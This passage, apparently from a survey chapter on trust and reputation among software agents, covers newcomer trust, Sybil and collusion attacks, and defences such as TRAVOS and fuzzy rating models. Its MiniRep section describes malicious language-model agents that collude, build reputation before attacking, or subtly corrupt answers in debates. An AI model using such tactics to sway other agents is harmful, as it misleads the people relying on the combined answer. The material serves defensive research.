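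This comparison leaves out what the buyer would learn from an order. Suppose that half of all newcomers deliver well 90% of the time and the other half only 10%, which again averages 0.5. A trial order from East lowers the buyer's expected gain by 3.3. If the delivery succeeds, the chance that East is one of the good newcomers rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its chance of succeeding next time rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each later order from East then has an expected gain of 6.4, 3.1 more than North's. If the delivery fails, the buyer goes back to North. The trial succeeds half the time, so it adds about 1.5 to the expected gain of each later order, which more than makes up for the initial 3.3 if the buyer plans at least three more orders.

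A smaller trial order costs less but also reveals less about how East would handle a large one.

### Reasoning with a fuzzy cognitive map

The buyer may know something about East even without a record. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Pezzulo build trust from beliefs about whether a provider is able and willing to do the task, whether it will do harm, and whether outside circumstances will help or hinder the task. These beliefs come from the agent's own experience, other agents' reports, the category the provider belongs to, and reasoning from other facts. The buyer has no experience or reports of East, but it may know that East is a licensed wholesaler, and it can work out that a rail strike will delay East's deliveries.

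They combine the beliefs in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts joined by weighted causal links. Each concept has a value between −1 and 1, and so does the weight of each link. At every step, concept $i$ takes the new value

$$A_i(t) = f\Bigl(\sum_j w_{ji}\,A_j(t-1)\Bigr),$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the link from concept $j$. The function $f$ squashes the sum so that it stays in range. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, turns 0.5 into 0.46 and 2 into 0.96. The program repeats the step until the values stop changing.

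Castelfranchi and colleagues applied their map to a patient at home who can either call a doctor or use a medical machine, in an emergency or for routine care. The illustrative numbers below show how the situation can change the choice.

| Belief | Doctor | Machine | Weight in routine care | Weight in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Willing and available | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
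| Harmless | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In routine care, the weighted sum is 0.74 for the doctor and 0.54 for the machine. The hyperbolic tangent converts these sums to trust values of 0.63 and 0.49. In an emergency, trust in the doctor drops to 0.46 and trust in the machine rises to 0.60, because the machine is already in the house.

The map shows the patient why the machine wins, but not whether 0.5 is the right weight for availability. The designer sets the weights by hand, and the map does not learn from what happens to patients. If the designer gave availability a weight of 0.1 in both situations, the map would recommend the doctor every time.

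A later map by Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, in *From Manifesta to Krypta*, gives experience and ability a weight of 1 and disposition a weight of 0.5. External factors also end up with half the weight of experience. The map has no loops, and only its final concept squashes its input, so trust reduces to

$$T = f(E + A + 0.5D + 0.5X),$$

where $E$ is experience, $A$ ability, $D$ disposition and $X$ external factors. Because $f$ always increases, the map ranks providers in the same order as a plain weighted sum.

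A cognitive map is more useful than a sum when concepts affect one another in a loop. For instance, trust brings a provider more orders, the extra work makes it less able to deliver on time, and late deliveries lower trust. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy workload can reduce ability, but they leave such effects out of their map. A trust value of 0 in the map can mean either no evidence or mixed evidence, as it can on the rescaled Beta scale.

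### Judging strangers by category

Falcone and colleagues call a provider's visible signs *manifesta* and its hidden qualities *krypta*, terms they take from Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta. A sign such as a dentist's licence places a stranger in a category, and the category gives a likely range for each hidden quality. In their medical example, highly skilled dentists have manual skill between 80 and 100, and less skilled ones between 40 and 60.

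The agent then compares these ranges with what the task requires. For each requirement, a category scores 1 if the requirement is below its range, 0 if it is above, and within the range the score falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the requirement rises. The agent averages the scores and divides the average by 1 plus the number of required qualities that the category lacks altogether.

A dental operation requires training in dentistry and values of 80 for manual skill, expertise and problem solving. A highly skilled dentist scores 1 on these requirements, and a less skilled one scores 0.3. A highly skilled surgeon, who meets every requirement except the dental training, scores 0.5. By these scores, a patient should prefer a good surgeon to a poor dentist, which suggests that halving the score is too mild a penalty for lacking the essential qualification.

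Falcone and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated doctors, at least 30 of them from the right specialty. Agents chose a doctor in each of 200 rounds, and the experimenters repeated every test 30 times. A score of 1 means the agent chose the best doctor available. The table gives the results for the dental operation, first without outside influences and then with outside influences that could change a result by up to 20% in either direction.

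| Basis for choosing | No outside influence | Strong outside influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Own experience | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Categories | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Categories and experience | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Categories and circumstances | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The agent that used only its own experience tried all 100 doctors once before settling on the best, so it spent half the test choosing more or less at random. An agent that used categories to narrow the search needed only about 25 rounds. In a test of 2,000 rounds, the experience-only agent would also have averaged about 0.98, while the category-only agent would have stayed at 0.86, because it never learns which dentist is best. Categories therefore help most early on, and in markets where providers come and go so fast that most are always new.

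Categories also helped less when the task did not point to a specialty. For an infection that any doctor might treat, the category-only agent scored 0.92 and the experience-only agent 0.84, and combining them brought no further gain.

The simulation generously assumed that the agents knew the categories in advance and that the visible signs were always accurate. In an open market, a fraudulent agent would forge these signs, such as a dentist's licence.

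### Learning which traits predict ability

*Facing Openness with Socio Cognitive Trust and Categories*, by Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues, partly removes the first assumption. Its agents still receive a list of categories, but they learn how well each one predicts success. Each link in their map has a weight and an uncertainty. The program compares predicted results with actual ones and changes each weight in proportion to the error, the value passing through the link, and the link's uncertainty.

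The uncertainty is 1 for links from single categories such as "surgeon", 0.1 for links near the top of the map, and 0 for the link from direct experience. An agent can therefore quickly revise its belief about whether surgeons are good at treating chickenpox, but it only slowly revises how much the provider's own qualities matter compared with circumstances, and it never changes the weight of its own experience.

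In the test, agents had to find someone to treat chickenpox among 100 providers drawn from 2,500 profiles, with five providers replaced in every round. The results are averages over 20 runs of 150 rounds each. The learning map predicted results to within 0.1 after 16 rounds, while a neural network needed about 32. But the network eventually chose better providers, scoring about 0.95 against 0.85 for the map. A decision tree, which sorts providers by a series of yes-or-no questions, never became fully stable.

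The starting weights strongly affected how fast a map learned. A map that began with weights based on the requirements of the task learned in 6 rounds, while one that began with deliberately misleading weights took about 50, although it ended up giving weight to much the same categories. An ordinary map that started with every category at 1 ended with weights of 0.99 for "paediatrician", 0.09 for "surgeon", 0.9 for "cautious" and 0 for "impulsive".

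### Unfair and self-confirming judgments

One of the traits in the chickenpox test was the provider's sex. The designers had written "female" into the task's requirements, so any advantage for women came only from that choice. Venanzi and colleagues conclude that the best profile is a cautious female paediatrician, but the map's final weights for "female" and "male" were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.48. An agent that inherits such a requirement from its owner would mark down every male doctor before seeing any of his work. Venanzi and colleagues also mention an earlier trust model whose designers called their rules for avoiding certain partners "prejudice filters".

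Judging a newcomer by its category can be unfair even when the category is relevant, since the newcomer may be much better than the average member of its group. A buyer that avoids the whole group will never discover this. Falcone and colleagues concede that an agent that searches only its favoured categories cannot find the best provider if that provider is outside them.

Bad luck can have the same result as prejudice. Suppose members of a group deliver well 70% of the time, and each buyer gives up on the group if its first two dealings with members fail. Then 9% of buyers will give up after those two dealings. As with an adviser's false warning, they will never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

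The buyer can limit the damage by using the category only as a base rate in Jøsang's formula. If two strangers come from groups with base rates of 0.8 and 0.4, their estimates start 0.4 apart, and the gap shrinks to 0.07 after each has had ten dealings with the same results. But a provider can't build a record until somebody places a first order, so the buyer should reserve some trial orders for groups it doesn't favour.

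### Discounts, deposits and small first contracts

A newcomer can also make itself a better choice. East may know that it delivers well 90% of the time, but the buyer assumes only 50%. If East has no certified references from earlier customers, it can cut its price. To match North's expected gain of 3.3, it would have to charge 6.7 instead of 10.

A deposit would cost East less. Suppose that East pays the buyer 7 whenever a delivery fails. Even with a trust of 0.5, the buyer's expected gain is now

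$$0.5\times 20+0.5\times 7-10=3.5,$$

slightly more than North offers. East expects to pay out only 0.7 per order, because it fails in only 10% of cases. A provider that fails in 90% of cases would expect to pay 6.3, so the willingness to offer a deposit is itself evidence of reliability. Somebody still has to hold the money and decide whether the delivery failed.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, give examples of concessions that newcomers make in practice. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once, and new sellers may have to accept lower prices. When two strangers trade cards for the game *Magic* online, the one without a reputation sends first and risks getting nothing back.

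Newcomers also commonly start with small contracts, which limit the buyer's loss. In Friedman and Resnick's analysis, this is less efficient than a concession to the established party, such as a discount. A discount moves money from the newcomer to the buyer, whereas a small contract deprives both of the gains from a larger one.

### Providers that learn what buyers value

A discount may win East a first order, but further orders depend on whether its service suits the buyer. Aref calls the provider's task of earning trust "trust establishment" and proposes three models for it.

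The first model relies only on how often customers return. The provider counts each customer's purchases, giving less weight to older purchases, and compares customers with one another. It then adjusts how much service each customer gets above its minimum. It raises this extra by 1% for customers who rarely return, lowers it by 1% for its most loyal customers to save money, and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

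The size of these steps depends on how satisfied customers are overall. If satisfaction falls, the provider should improve its service faster and cut it more cautiously. But the printed formulas make both steps larger. If the average return rate drops by 5%, the 1% increase and the 1% cut for loyal customers both become about 6%.

In the second model, customers report their satisfaction as a single number, and the provider guesses how much each aspect of the service matters to them. If East improves its delivery speed by 0.2 and has given speed a weight of 0.3, it expects satisfaction to rise by 0.06. If satisfaction rises by at least that much, East raises its guess for the weight of speed. Otherwise, it lowers the guess. East uses these guesses to improve the important aspects first for dissatisfied customers and to cut back on the unimportant ones for satisfied customers.

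The guesses can be wrong if East changes several things at once. If it also introduces nicer packaging, the model compares the whole rise in satisfaction with each change separately, so it may attribute the improvement to packaging when speed caused all of it.

Aref's third model combines return rates with stated satisfaction. In simulations with 10 providers and 90 buyers, it wasted the least effort. Undemanding buyers, which needed at most 35% of the maximum service, received more than 60% under the first model, about 50% under the second and about 40% under the third. Buyers that needed at least 65% received about 80% under the second model and about 70% under the third.

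With undemanding buyers, however, the third model earned the lowest trust, about 80%, and it tended to leave more demands partly unmet. In most other settings, all three models earned more trust than an older method in which providers set their service according to their own reputation.

The providers in each run were all honest, used the same model and started at the same time. No newcomer had to win customers from an established rival, so the results show how a provider can tune its service once it has customers, but not whether tuning would help it break into a market.

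### Cheap new names and the cost of distrust

East might also be an old provider under a new name. If newcomers start with a trust of 0.7, North, whose record gives it a trust of only 0.667, would do better to return under a new name. When providers can change names without penalty, none has reason to keep a reputation below the starting value, so a high starting value protects cheats as well as honest newcomers.

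Friedman and Resnick work out how much distrust is needed. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat that meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. In each period, a fraction $a$ of the population leaves and newcomers take its place. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

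If names were permanent, the population could trust all newcomers and punish cheats in the next period. If members can change names freely, a cheat can collect the extra payoff of 1 and return as a trusted newcomer. The population could still deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating for good after a single offense, but then one malicious member, or one honest member who presses the wrong key, could ruin the market.

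A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established members cooperate with one another but cheat newcomers with probability $q$, while newcomers always cooperate. Being cheated costs a newcomer 2 compared with mutual cooperation, and it meets an established member in a fraction $1-a$ of cases. An established member earns an extra 1 when it cheats a newcomer, which it meets in a fraction $a$ of cases. Having an established name is therefore worth $2(1-a)q + aq = (2-a)q$ per period. A cheat gains 1 now but loses this advantage in the next period, unless it leaves first. If we ignore mistakes, cheating does not pay as long as

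$$(1-a)(2-a)\,q \ge 1.$$

If 10% of members leave each period, $q$ has to be about 0.58. Established members then cheat honest newcomers in more than half of their meetings, and a newcomer's expected earnings in its first period drop from 1 to slightly below 0. Over an average stay of ten periods, each member loses about 0.53 out of a possible 10 under this arrangement.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better than distrusting newcomers when the population is large and members occasionally make mistakes. A stable arrangement must make an established name worth more than a new one, and transferring value from newcomers to established members is the least wasteful way to do this. Distrust in this model is a deterrent rather than an estimate of quality, so it would be necessary even if every newcomer were able to cooperate.

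An entry fee could replace the dues, but a single fee does not suit everyone. With the same 10% turnover, a fee of 1.1 deters a member who values money normally. Deterring a rich member who values money a hundredth as much would take a fee of 111, more than ten times what an ordinary member can gain in a whole stay.

Friedman and Resnick propose a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each market. It signs the pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it knows who has a certificate but not which pseudonym belongs to whom. A newcomer with such an identifier can be trusted from the start because it cannot escape a bad record by changing pseudonyms. Since programs are easy to copy, a market for software agents would have to certify the agents' owners. This would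 also stop one owner from running many fake identities at once.

### Proving a claim without a history

A permanent name gives East something to lose, but it doesn't show that East has the goods. CCTI, a British research centre announced in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant, wants agents to prove such claims cryptographically. In its example, a supplier's agent tells a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier that its company meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the records behind these claims are confidential.

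The centre plans to solve this in two steps. An attestation first ties data to its source, for instance through a digital signature from a sensor or an auditor. A second kind of proof then shows, without disclosing the signed data, that it supports a claim. For example, East could prove that it has at least 1,000 components in stock without revealing the exact number. CCTI hypothesises that such proofs will let agents reach agreements that would otherwise fail.

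East can produce a valid proof of a false claim about its emissions if the underlying data is wrong, for example because a sensor is on the wrong chimney. As with certified references, East could also leave out unfavourable records unless someone attests that the set is complete.

A proof of what East has now also doesn't show what East will do next. East may have 1,000 components on Monday and sell them to someone else on Tuesday. In a cognitive map, the proof would raise the buyer's belief in East's ability but not in its willingness.

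ARIA, the government agency funding the centre, lists cryptographic commitments to specific actions among the new techniques. These commitments can go further when a program carries out the action itself. For example, East could lock its deposit of 7 in a program that pays the buyer unless a signed delivery confirmation arrives by Friday. The goods might still not arrive, but the buyer would then be sure of compensation. Someone other than the buyer, such as the courier, should sign the confirmation, because the buyer would gain by withholding its signature when the goods arrive.

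## Resisting false reports, collusion and fake identities

A locked deposit protects the buyer if East breaks its promises. But the buyer also relies on advisers' reports about a provider, and an adviser may lie to help a friend, to earn money, or because it is the provider under another name.

### What attackers gain and what the buyer sees

*Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (Gaur, Sharma and Bedi, 2013) includes a table of common attacks on reputation systems, which describes six attacks from the buyer's side.

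| Attack | What the attacker gains | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a friend ("ballot stuffing") | Orders the friend has not earned | Ratings well above what the friend delivers |
| Slander of a rival ("badmouthing") | The rival's customers | Low ratings that it rarely tests, because it buys elsewhere |
| Honest reports until a lie pays | Full belief for one valuable lie | A long accurate record, then one large error |
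| Collusion | High ratings for every member of the group | Agents that praise one another but get little praise from outsiders |
| Many fake identities (a "Sybil attack") | The influence of a crowd | New advisers that agree and have rated little else |
| Small honest deals, then a large fraud | More from the fraud than the honest deals cost | An excellent record made up of cheap orders |

Several of these patterns also have innocent explanations, such as the differences in taste described earlier. Some false ratings come from real customers, and a certificate that limits each person to one identity would not stop these. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *A Fuzzy Logic Based Reputation Model Against Unfair Ratings*, mention a company that offered 100 ratings from real users for a piece of music on iTunes.

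The last attack works whenever a seller's reputation doesn't depend on the value of each sale. Gaur and colleagues propose changing a seller's reputation $R$ by $\eta R$ after each sale, where $\eta = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda x})$ and $x$ is the value of the sale. With their settings, a sale of 100 changes a reputation of 0.45 by 0.236. A sale of 2,500 is 25 times as large but changes it by 0.416, less than twice as much. A seller that cheats on the larger sale drops to 0.034 but can get back above 0.45 with seven honest sales of 100 each, 700 in total, if we ignore a small discount for repeated sales to the same buyer.

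### Five fake advisers for South

Suppose the buyer has not yet ordered from South, and its three advisers give South a weighted rating of 0.618. South's owner now registers five programs as advisers, and each rates South 1.0. The buyer has never heard of them and gives each a default credibility of 0.5 (illustrative, like the other settings below). The weighted rating becomes

$$\frac{1.05 + 5\times 0.5\times 1.0}{1.7 + 5\times 0.5} = \frac{3.55}{4.2} = 0.845.$$

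The fakes now have 60% of the total weight. If a good delivery is worth 20 to the buyer and North offers an expected gain of 3.3, South could win the order while charging up to 9.0 before the attack and up to 13.6 after it.

| Defence | South's rating | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.845 | |
| Default credibility of 0.1 | 0.705 | 25 fakes bring back 0.845 |
| Default credibility of 0 | 0.618 | Honest new advisers have no influence |
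| Strangers share at most 20% of the weight | 0.694 | A hundred honest strangers count no more than one |
| Drop the rating furthest from the average | 0.938 | Removes B, the most credible adviser |
| Weighted median | 1.0 | Fails once fakes have over half the weight |

A default of 0 works best here, and the buyer can reduce its drawback by recording new advisers' reports without counting them. Once it has compared enough of these reports with actual deliveries, it can start to give the advisers weight. Fake advisers can also pass this test by first reporting honestly on other providers, but they need time and real information to do so.

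A registration fee would make fake identities expensive. Five identities would have to cost more than 4.6 in total to make the attack unprofitable on a single order, and more than 46 if South expects ten orders. But an honest adviser earns nothing from its reports, so even a small fee may drive it away. Traupman describes a related approach in which new users must do some computation or solve a CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to keep out programs, so it makes little sense in a market whose honest members are also programs.

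### Discounting advisers by their past accuracy

In *TRAVOS*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) use probabilities to decide how much of a report to believe. An adviser reports how many of its dealings with a provider went well and how many badly, and the buyer turns these counts into a Beta estimate. The buyer then looks up earlier occasions when the same adviser's reports led to a similar estimate, and checks how its own dealings turned out.

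To define "similar", TRAVOS divides the scale into bins, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4. It builds a second beta distribution from the outcomes that followed the adviser's earlier reports in the same bin. The share of that distribution inside the bin is the adviser's accuracy, $\rho$. Suppose an adviser's estimates of 0.7 always concern providers that succeed 70% of the time. After 10 such reports and 7 good deliveries, $\rho$ is 0.54, and after 100 reports and 70 good deliveries it is about 0.97. Under the fixed tolerance described earlier, this honest adviser would have lost credibility after every delivery.

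With no history, the distribution is flat and a fifth of it lies in each of the five bins, so a stranger starts at 0.2. TRAVOS then moves the report's average $E$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ towards those of the flat distribution, 0.5 and 0.289:

$$\bar{E} = 0.5 + \rho\,(E-0.5), \qquad \bar{\sigma} = 0.289 + \rho\,(\sigma-0.289).$$

Finally, it converts the result back into counts and adds these up over all the advisers.

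The adjustment to $\sigma$ matters because a liar can claim any number of dealings. Suppose each of South's five fakes claims 100 good dealings and no bad ones, while B, with an accuracy of 0.8, reports 9 good and 11 bad. The raw counts would give South an estimate of 0.98. TRAVOS reduces each fake's claim to about 1.05 good dealings and 0.38 bad ones, and B's report to 4.4 good and 5.2 bad. The estimate is then 0.57, compared with 0.46 from B's report alone. Even thousands of such fakes could not raise the estimate above 0.74.

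If the buyer orders from South and the delivery fails, the accuracy of these fakes for high ratings drops from 0.2 to 0.04. South's owner can then replace them with five new ones, which start at 0.2.

TRAVOS gives less protection against an adviser that lies only when it benefits from lying. After ten cases in which the adviser praised a provider that then delivered well, TRAVOS estimates the adviser's accuracy for high ratings at 0.91. If the adviser then falsely claims 100 good dealings, the claim counts as 39, about 37 times as much as the same claim from a stranger. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes agents do not change their behaviour. In a survey of Bayesian trust models, another researcher named Liu adds that TRAVOS needs a long history with each adviser and does not discount old reports.

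### When most advisers lie

The Beta Reputation System has a simpler filter that ignores reports far from the average. It needs no history, but it assumes that most advisers are accurate. Fake identities make this assumption easy to break, and it can also fail without them. Teacy and colleagues point out that if nobody has dealt with a provider, the only agents that offer an opinion will be those with a reason to lie.

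They compared the two methods in a simulated market of 101 providers, whose chances of success ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A buyer with no experience of the providers consulted 20 advisers. Lying advisers reported the opposite of what they knew, so a provider with a true average of 0.9 was reported as 0.1. The benchmark was a buyer that guessed 0.5 for every provider, which is wrong by 0.25 on average.

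When half the advisers lied, both methods did better than guessing. TRAVOS improved as the buyer gained experience with the advisers, while the filter did not. When all the advisers lied, both did worse than guessing, although TRAVOS did less badly. It discounts lies but still gives them some weight, and there were no honest reports to offset them. Reversing these liars' reports would have been very useful to a buyer, but TRAVOS only moves a report towards 0.5.

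The filter had a small advantage when every adviser was honest but inaccurate and the buyer had fewer than ten past interactions with each. Random errors partly cancel out in an average, so the filter did not have to identify the reliable advisers.

In another test, half the advisers lied and the buyer had ten past interactions with each adviser. For a while, the buyer made larger errors when it combined their reports with its own dealings than when it used its own dealings alone. This effect disappeared when the buyer had twenty past interactions with each adviser.

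TRAVOS limits the risk by asking for advice only when the buyer's confidence in its own estimate is too low. Confidence is the probability that the true value lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, the buyer's ten dealings with North give a confidence of 0.53. If the owner requires 0.5, the buyer will not ask anyone about North, so lies about North cannot affect it, but it must still ask about South.

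### A fuzzy model against unfair ratings

Liu and colleagues combine three facts about a rating with fuzzy rules:

- *Recency* is $\lambda^{t}$ for a rating that is $t$ time periods old. In their example $\lambda$ is 0.95.
- *Similarity* compares the adviser's past ratings with the buyer's, for products that both have rated.
- *Confidence* grows with the number of products the adviser has rated. In their example it rises from 0 for one product to 1 for twenty.

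They measure similarity by the cosine formula, where $r_j$ and $\hat{r}_j$ are the buyer's and the adviser's ratings of product $j$:

$$\frac{\sum_j r_j \hat{r}_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j r_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \hat{r}_j^2}}.$$

Each input can be low, medium or high, and 27 rules cover every combination. The output is the weight of the rating, from "very low" (0) to "very high" (1). The product's reputation is the weighted average of all its ratings.

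In one example, an adviser's rating is 34 periods old, so its recency is only 0.17. But the adviser and the buyer have rated seven other products almost identically, which gives a similarity of 0.997, and the adviser has rated 64 products, which gives a confidence of 1. The rule for old ratings from similar and experienced advisers applies most strongly. Its output is "high", so the rating gets a weight of 0.75. Multiplying the three inputs would give a weight of 0.17.

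The attacks came from a competition with a prize. The organisers took real ratings, from 1 to 5, that 300 users of a Chinese website had given to 300 products over 150 days. Each player controlled 20 fake users and tried to lower the rating of one product, which had 134 genuine ratings. The players submitted 13,084 attacks. Liu and colleagues compared their model with having no defence and with one statistical model, by Weng and others, that judges each adviser by its past ratings. They measured how far each attack moved the product's reputation for users who had not rated it.

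| | Average user | Worst-affected user |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4 to 0.5 in 7,168 attacks | Same as average |
| Weng's model | 0.1 to 0.2 in all attacks | 1.0 to 1.1 in 13,019 attacks |
| Fuzzy model | Below 0.1 in 13,065 attacks | Below 0.1 in 10,203 attacks, never 0.4 or more |

Weng's model reduced the average damage but left some users much worse off than they would have been with no defence. Those users had rated few products in common with other genuine users, so the model gave genuine ratings little credibility. The fake users' ratings were chosen to overlap with theirs, so the model gave those ratings more credibility. In nine attacks, the worst-affected user's estimate moved by almost 3 points.

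The fuzzy model also resisted attack when fakes outnumbered genuine raters. The experimenters combined up to ten attacks, for a total of 200 fakes against 134 genuine ratings, and the damage rose only slightly. The model can withstand a dishonest majority because it compares each adviser with the buyer rather than with the other advisers.

The model did worse than Weng's in five of the 13,084 single attacks. In all five, the fakes had first rated other products fairly, which gave them high similarity. Liu and colleagues leave this kind of attack to future work. Its rarity in the data is not very reassuring, because the players were not targeting this model. If they had been, they would probably have used fair ratings more often.

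The cosine formula makes the trick easier. If a fake and the buyer have only one rated product in common, their similarity is always 1, even if one gave it 5 points and the other gave it 1. Suppose South's fakes have rated only South. They have no rated products in common with the buyer, so if the program treats that as zero similarity, their recent ratings get a very low weight and the attack fails. But if each fake also rates one product that the buyer has rated, its similarity rises to 1, and the rule for a recent rating from a similar but inexperienced adviser gives its rating a medium weight of 0.5, the same as the default credibility that raised South to 0.845. The owner could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of shared products.

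The experiment also does not show whether the fuzzy rules were responsible for the good results, because Liu and colleagues did not test a plain formula with the same three inputs or compare their model with TRAVOS.

### Why treating all identities alike fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation measure can resist fake identities. A measure is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who rated whom, so renaming the agents would not change the scores. The plain average of all ratings is one example.

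To see why, suppose that North has the best reputation in the market. South's owner could use fake identities to copy the whole market, including its customers, advisers and every rating, and put one of South's identities in North's place. The real market and the copy have the same pattern of ratings, so a symmetric measure has to give South's identity the same score as North. Better statistics cannot help, because nothing in the ratings distinguishes the real market from the copy. Real attackers rarely need a full copy, as the example with five fakes shows.

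The buyer knows that it is real itself, a fact the pattern leaves out. Cheng and Friedman show that measures that start from a particular agent and follow paths or flows of trust can resist fake identities under certain conditions. One such measure multiplies the trust values along the strongest path. If the buyer trusts C at 0.3 and C trusts a fake at 1.0, the fake gets 0.3. Adding more fakes can only lengthen the path, and each extra link multiplies the result by at most 1.

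A flow measure treats trust as the capacity of a pipe. If nobody the buyer trusts has endorsed the fakes, no flow reaches them and South stays at 0.618. If C endorses all five, their combined flow cannot exceed the 0.3 that enters C. The fakes then share a weight of 0.3, and South's rating rises only to

$$\frac{1.05 + 0.3}{1.7 + 0.3} = 0.675.$$

A thousand fakes behind C would have the same effect, as long as the buyer calculates one joint flow for all the advisers. If it calculates a separate flow for each fake, each gets 0.3 and South rises to 0.797.

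Deception is still possible with this approach, but the damage depends on how much the buyer trusts whoever was deceived. If the fakes persuaded B instead of C, they would share a weight of 0.8 and South would reach 0.74. The buyer should therefore hold advisers responsible for their endorsements as well as their ratings.

An honest newcomer that nobody has endorsed gets no weight either. The scores also depend on who is asking, so the market cannot publish a single ranking that everyone can rely on. In *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022), scores spread from a trusted starting point and shrink with distance, which limits what fake identities can gain but does not eliminate it.

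The alternative is to keep fake identities out. Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions such as all participants having similar resources. A market that uses Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers therefore depends on whoever issues them.

### Unreliable members in a debate between language models

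Teams of language models face the same attacks when they vote on an answer. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study debates in which several agents answer the same question, may revise their answers after seeing the others', and then combine them. In one of their examples, seven agents correctly give the centre of a circle as (3, −1), but three malicious agents with high reputations give (3, 1). With illustrative weights of 0.9 for each malicious agent and 0.35 for each honest one, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.45.

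MiniRep adjusts these weights by examining the current answers before combining them. It scores the quality of each answer based on its agreement with the others and a small language model's check of whether it is correct. A second program looks for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions. MiniRep also limits the total influence of agents built on the same underlying model. After choosing the final answer, it updates each agent's long-term and recent quality scores and its record of suspicious behaviour.

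The limit on groups would also help against South's fakes if the buyer knew they had the same owner. Counting the five as one adviser with a credibility of 0.5 would give South 0.705. MiniRep receives a list of which agents share a model, but South's owner has a strong incentive to hide the connection.

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and recognising emotions. They simulated seven kinds of attack. In some, the malicious agents agreed on one wrong answer or gave different arguments for the same false conclusion. In others, they behaved well to build a reputation before attacking, or changed a single arithmetic operation in a correct solution. Combining these attacks with different mixtures of models and choices of malicious agents gave 112 conditions per set of tasks. The table compares MiniRep's percentage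 scores with those of the best of seven other methods, which included a simple majority vote and the Beta estimate.

| Task | No attack: best rival | No attack: MiniRep | Under attack: best rival | Under attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Emotions, exact answer | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Emotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

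MiniRep's clear gain was in mathematics, where it beat every rival in 84 of the 112 conditions. Its lead there was 7.5 points without an attack and 7.6 points under attack, so most of the advantage seems to come from checking answers, which helps against honest mistakes as much as against lies. In programming, the best rival score fell by 1.6 points under attack, while MiniRep's average score did not fall. But MiniRep scored lower than the best rival without an attack, so it led by only 0.2 points under attack.

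When malicious agents in the programming tasks built a reputation before attacking, MiniRep beat the best rival in five of eight conditions and tied in two. TRAVOS handles this attack badly. Checking the current answer is a sensible remedy because an agent with a good record can still give a wrong answer, but a buyer can do this only if it can inspect the goods before paying.

All the methods worked from the same stored answers, with no actual rounds of debate. The experiment therefore shows how to combine answers from unreliable agents, but not whether MiniRep would work if those agents first persuaded the honest ones. The malicious agents were also always a minority.

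### Gradual weights and known rules

Fuzzy rules can reduce the damage from an attacker that knows where a filter draws the line. Suppose a buyer discards any rating more than 0.3 from its own estimate and counts all others fully. An attacker that exaggerates by just under 0.3 keeps its full weight. Now suppose the weight instead falls evenly from 1 for a rating that matches the estimate to 0 for one that is 0.6 away. The attacker's influence is its exaggeration $d$ times its weight,

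$$d\left(1-\frac{d}{0.6}\right),$$

which is largest at $d=0.3$, where it equals 0.15. The gradual weight thus halves the most that one adviser can achieve. In return, an honest adviser that differs by 0.1 loses a sixth of its weight. Gradual weights also prevent a tiny change in a rating from turning full belief into none. But this weight is a one-line formula, so the benefit comes from the gradual slope and an owner can have it without any fuzzy rules.

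Rules are more useful when several signs matter together. An agent's owner might write a rule that gives little weight to a stranger's praise if several other strangers gave the same rating on the same day, unless a trusted adviser agrees with it. Such a rule is easier to write than a formula, and the owner can add one as soon as a new kind of attack appears.

Each extra rule also gives an attacker something to exploit. The 27 rules that Liu and colleagues print contain a mistake that an attacker could use. If an adviser has high similarity and medium confidence, its rating gets a medium weight when it is new but a high weight when its recency is medium. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the weight of a false rating would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 over about 13 periods, so an attacker could post it early and wait. Similarly, for a new rating with medium confidence, raising the similarity from medium to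 high lowers the weight.

An attacker that can see the resulting scores can find such gaps without reading the rules. It submits ratings from spare identities, varies one input at a time, and records what changes. An owner can make this harder by keeping both the rules and the scores private. If each owner writes separate rules, an attacker must also start again with every buyer, whereas a standard rule base supplied with the software exposes all its users at once.

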